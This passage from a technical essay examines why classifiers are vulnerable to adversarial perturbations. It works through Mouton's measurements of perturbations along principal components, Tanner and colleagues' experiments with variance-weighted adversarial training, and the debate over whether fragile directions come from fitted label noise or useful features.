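Under the theorem's conditions, this bound goes to infinity while the standard risk goes to zero. When the tail holds nearly all the variance, $S$ is close to $T$ and the bound has the same form as the linear bound, $\varepsilon^2n\sigma^2/S$.

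The conditions are restrictive:

- The true function must itself be a linearized network whose weights are close to the starting weights. Both risks also use the linear approximation, so the theorem doesn't cover networks that learn new features during training.
- The label noise must have a fixed positive variance. Without noise the lower bound is zero.
- There must be many more inputs than examples, and the number of hidden units must far exceed the square of the number of inputs. The MNIST digits have 784 pixels and 60,000 training images, so they fail the first requirement. The second would call for far more than 600,000 hidden units.
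- The total variance $T$ must grow faster than $n^{3/4}$ but more slowly than $n$.

The guarantees also require very large samples to be useful. In Hao and Zhang's example, $d=n^2$ and $T$ grows as $n^{4/5}$. One term in the upper bound on the standard risk is $\sigma^2n^{-1/8}$. Ignoring constants, this term falls to a tenth of the noise variance only when $n$ reaches a hundred million. At that point $nS/T^2$ is about 40, and each example has $10^{16}$ inputs. The theorem proves that the linear mechanism can operate through a nonlinear layer, but gives no evidence that this happens in networks of ordinary size.

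### Where the smallest damaging changes lie

Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, measured how adversarial perturbations divide among the principal components of the data, which are the sample eigenvectors. The study used four groups of networks trained on small colour pictures and took the best, median and worst network from each, judged by test accuracy. For 10,000 images per network, Mouton searched for the smallest change that would alter the network's answer. The size of this change along each component, rescaled for each image and added up over all images, gave that component's share of the perturbation:

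| Principal components | Share of the data's variance | Share of the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 70% | about 1% or less |
| Middle | 29% | most of the remainder, and the largest share per component |
| Weakest | 1% | usually 40% to 80% |

Mouton concludes that adversarial perturbations avoid the directions of highest variance, but doesn't compare them with random perturbations, which might give similar totals for the strongest and weakest groups of components. Each picture has 3,072 values, and a random perturbation is expected to be spread equally across the same number of components. If the last one per cent of the variance is spread over 2,400 components, which is plausible for small photographs, about 78 per cent of a random perturbation would lie along them. If the strongest group has 30 components, about one per cent would lie along those.

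Mouton's measure, which adds up absolute sizes, also gives many small components more weight than the squared length does. If the 2,400 weakest components each have size 1 and 650 middle ones each have size 3, the weakest make up 55 per cent of the total by Mouton's measure but only 29 per cent of the squared length.

The peak in the middle components is harder to attribute to chance. For a linear classifier, the smallest change that alters the answer is parallel to $\hat w$, so each component's share is proportional to $|\hat w_i|$. If least squares had fitted label noise, the lowest-variance components would have the largest shares. Ridge regression would produce a peak in the middle, because its noise coefficients are largest where $\mu_i=\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.01$, the typical noise coefficients at variances of 1, 0.01 and 0.0001 are in the ratio 1 to 5 to 1. Stopping gradient descent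 early produces a similar peak. The measured peak is therefore compatible with regularized fitting of noise, but doesn't favour that explanation, because it would also appear if the middle components carried useful information about the label.

Another result in the thesis better supports the claim that accuracy and sensitivity depend on different directions. Mouton asked whether the distance from training images to the decision boundary predicts which networks do well on test data. With no restriction on direction, this distance is the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation, and it predicted test accuracy poorly, with an average score of 5.7 on a benchmark of eight groups of networks. When Mouton measured the distance only along the strongest principal components, the score rose to 28.1. In the two groups where Mouton also measured it along weaker components, it predicted accuracy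 less well. This is what the formula for standard risk would suggest.

Research on larger models has so far produced only an analogy to low-variance data directions. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026), in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, report that attacks on models that process images and text tend to move internal representations towards the directions that the models' weight matrices shrink most. These directions are defined by the weights, and the data may vary a lot or a little along them.

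### Defending components according to their variance

*A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) tests on real images whether protecting weak directions helps. The classifiers were linear, so the experiment tests the theory's assumptions about data, not its application to networks. One classifier was trained to tell cars from trucks in CIFAR-10, using the first 2,500 principal components, and another to separate two groups of clothing types in FashionMNIST, using the first 500.

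During training, an imaginary attacker could reduce the classifier's output for the correct class by

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_iD_i\hat w_i^2},$$

where $D_i$ sets how strongly training protects component $i$. Tanner and colleagues compared equal protection for all components, protection in proportion to the variance $\mu_i$, and protection in proportion to $1/\mu_i$. Setting $D_i=\mu_i$ gives the Mahalanobis budget, under which a large coefficient on a weak direction costs almost nothing.

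They conclude that equal and inverse protection work well compared with protection in proportion to variance. This agrees with the linear theory, in which a defence against Euclidean attacks must shrink large coefficients on weak directions. Equal protection already does this by penalizing all squared coefficients equally.

The errors on unperturbed car and truck images also fit the theory. Without adversarial training, the classifier got 22.25 per cent of them wrong. Protection in proportion to variance hardly changed this error, at 22.10 per cent. Equal protection lowered it to 19.50 per cent and inverse protection to 19.65 per cent, and these two results differ by three pictures out of 2,000. Ridge regression similarly lowered both risks in the example with two sensors by shrinking a noisy weak coefficient. On the clothing pictures, by contrast, the ordinary error was between 3.9 and 4.0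 per cent with every method.

Tanner and colleagues also attacked the undefended classifiers along selected components only. The figures are error rates:

| Attack allowed on | Cars and trucks | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| No components | 22.25% | 3.96% |
| All components | 26.45% | 6.35% |
| "Robust" components only | 22.30% | 4.27% |
| "Non-robust" components only | 26.45% | 5.95% |

This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Tanner and colleagues chose the cutoff between robust and non-robust components by hand, so that the non-robust ones would account for most of the damage. Their measure of robustness also subtracts the same attack term from every component, so it ranks components by how much they help classify the training images, which is related to variance but not the same.

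### Useful but fragile features

The main alternative to the noise mechanism is that networks are sensitive along certain directions because those directions carry real information. Images may contain patterns that predict the label well but that people don't notice, and a network that learns them will be both accurate and fragile. The thermometers on either side of a panel are a similar case, since the weak direction there had a large true coefficient. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* argues for this explanation. Mouton recounts an experiment from the paper in which a network was trained only on adversarially altered images, labelled with the wrong classes that the alterations had produced. The network still generalized to ordinary test images.

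The alterations must therefore contain some useful signal. But the useful part need not be what makes the original network fragile. Suppose the two-sensor predictor has coefficients of 1 on the sum and 10 on the difference, where the 10 is an accident of label noise. An attacker shifts inputs parallel to these coefficients, up or down at random, and labels each one by the direction of its shift. On average, a new predictor that takes one gradient step from zero on these examples also gets coefficients in the ratio 1 to 10. The difference hardly varies in ordinary data, so the new predictor's output has a correlation of 0.995 with the true values. It predicts well because of the sum, although the difference accounts for 99 per cent of the squared length of each shift. (Least squares trained to convergence on the same examples would rely almost entirely on the difference and predict badly,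 so the result depends on the training method.)

Mouton describes two other explanations, both based on the idea that real images may lie near a curved surface in the space of all possible images. The first is that adversarial examples lie off this surface. This is close to the linear account, because moving an input along a low-variance direction also takes it away from the usual data. The second is that training bends the decision boundary until it closely follows the surface. A linear predictor's boundary cannot bend, so if this is the main cause of adversarial examples, the linear results do not cover it.

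Changing the label noise alone would test the noise mechanism more directly. Mouton trained networks of different sizes on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with some labels deliberately corrupted, and the mislabelled training images ended up very close to a decision boundary. Fitting wrong labels can therefore make a network fragile near those images. This could be the local effect that Peng and Yang describe, in which an attacker moves an input onto a badly labelled example. Under the linear mechanism, correctly labelled images far from any mislabelled one should also become easier to attack.

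Attacks that transfer from one network to another could also help separate noise from useful features. Mouton suggests that the similar perturbation shares of different networks help explain why adversarial examples often transfer. But the shares ignore sign, so a predictor with coefficients 1 and 10 has the same shares as one with coefficients 1 and −10, even though the shift that most raises one prediction lowers the other.

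In the million-direction example, two interpolators fitted to separate sets of 1,000 examples have nearly unrelated weak coefficients. A shift that changes the first interpolator's prediction by 1 changes the second's by only about 0.01. Strong transfer between networks trained on separate images would therefore suggest shared features rather than this kind of noise fitting. Transfer between networks trained on the same images could have either cause, because those networks have also fitted the same label noise.
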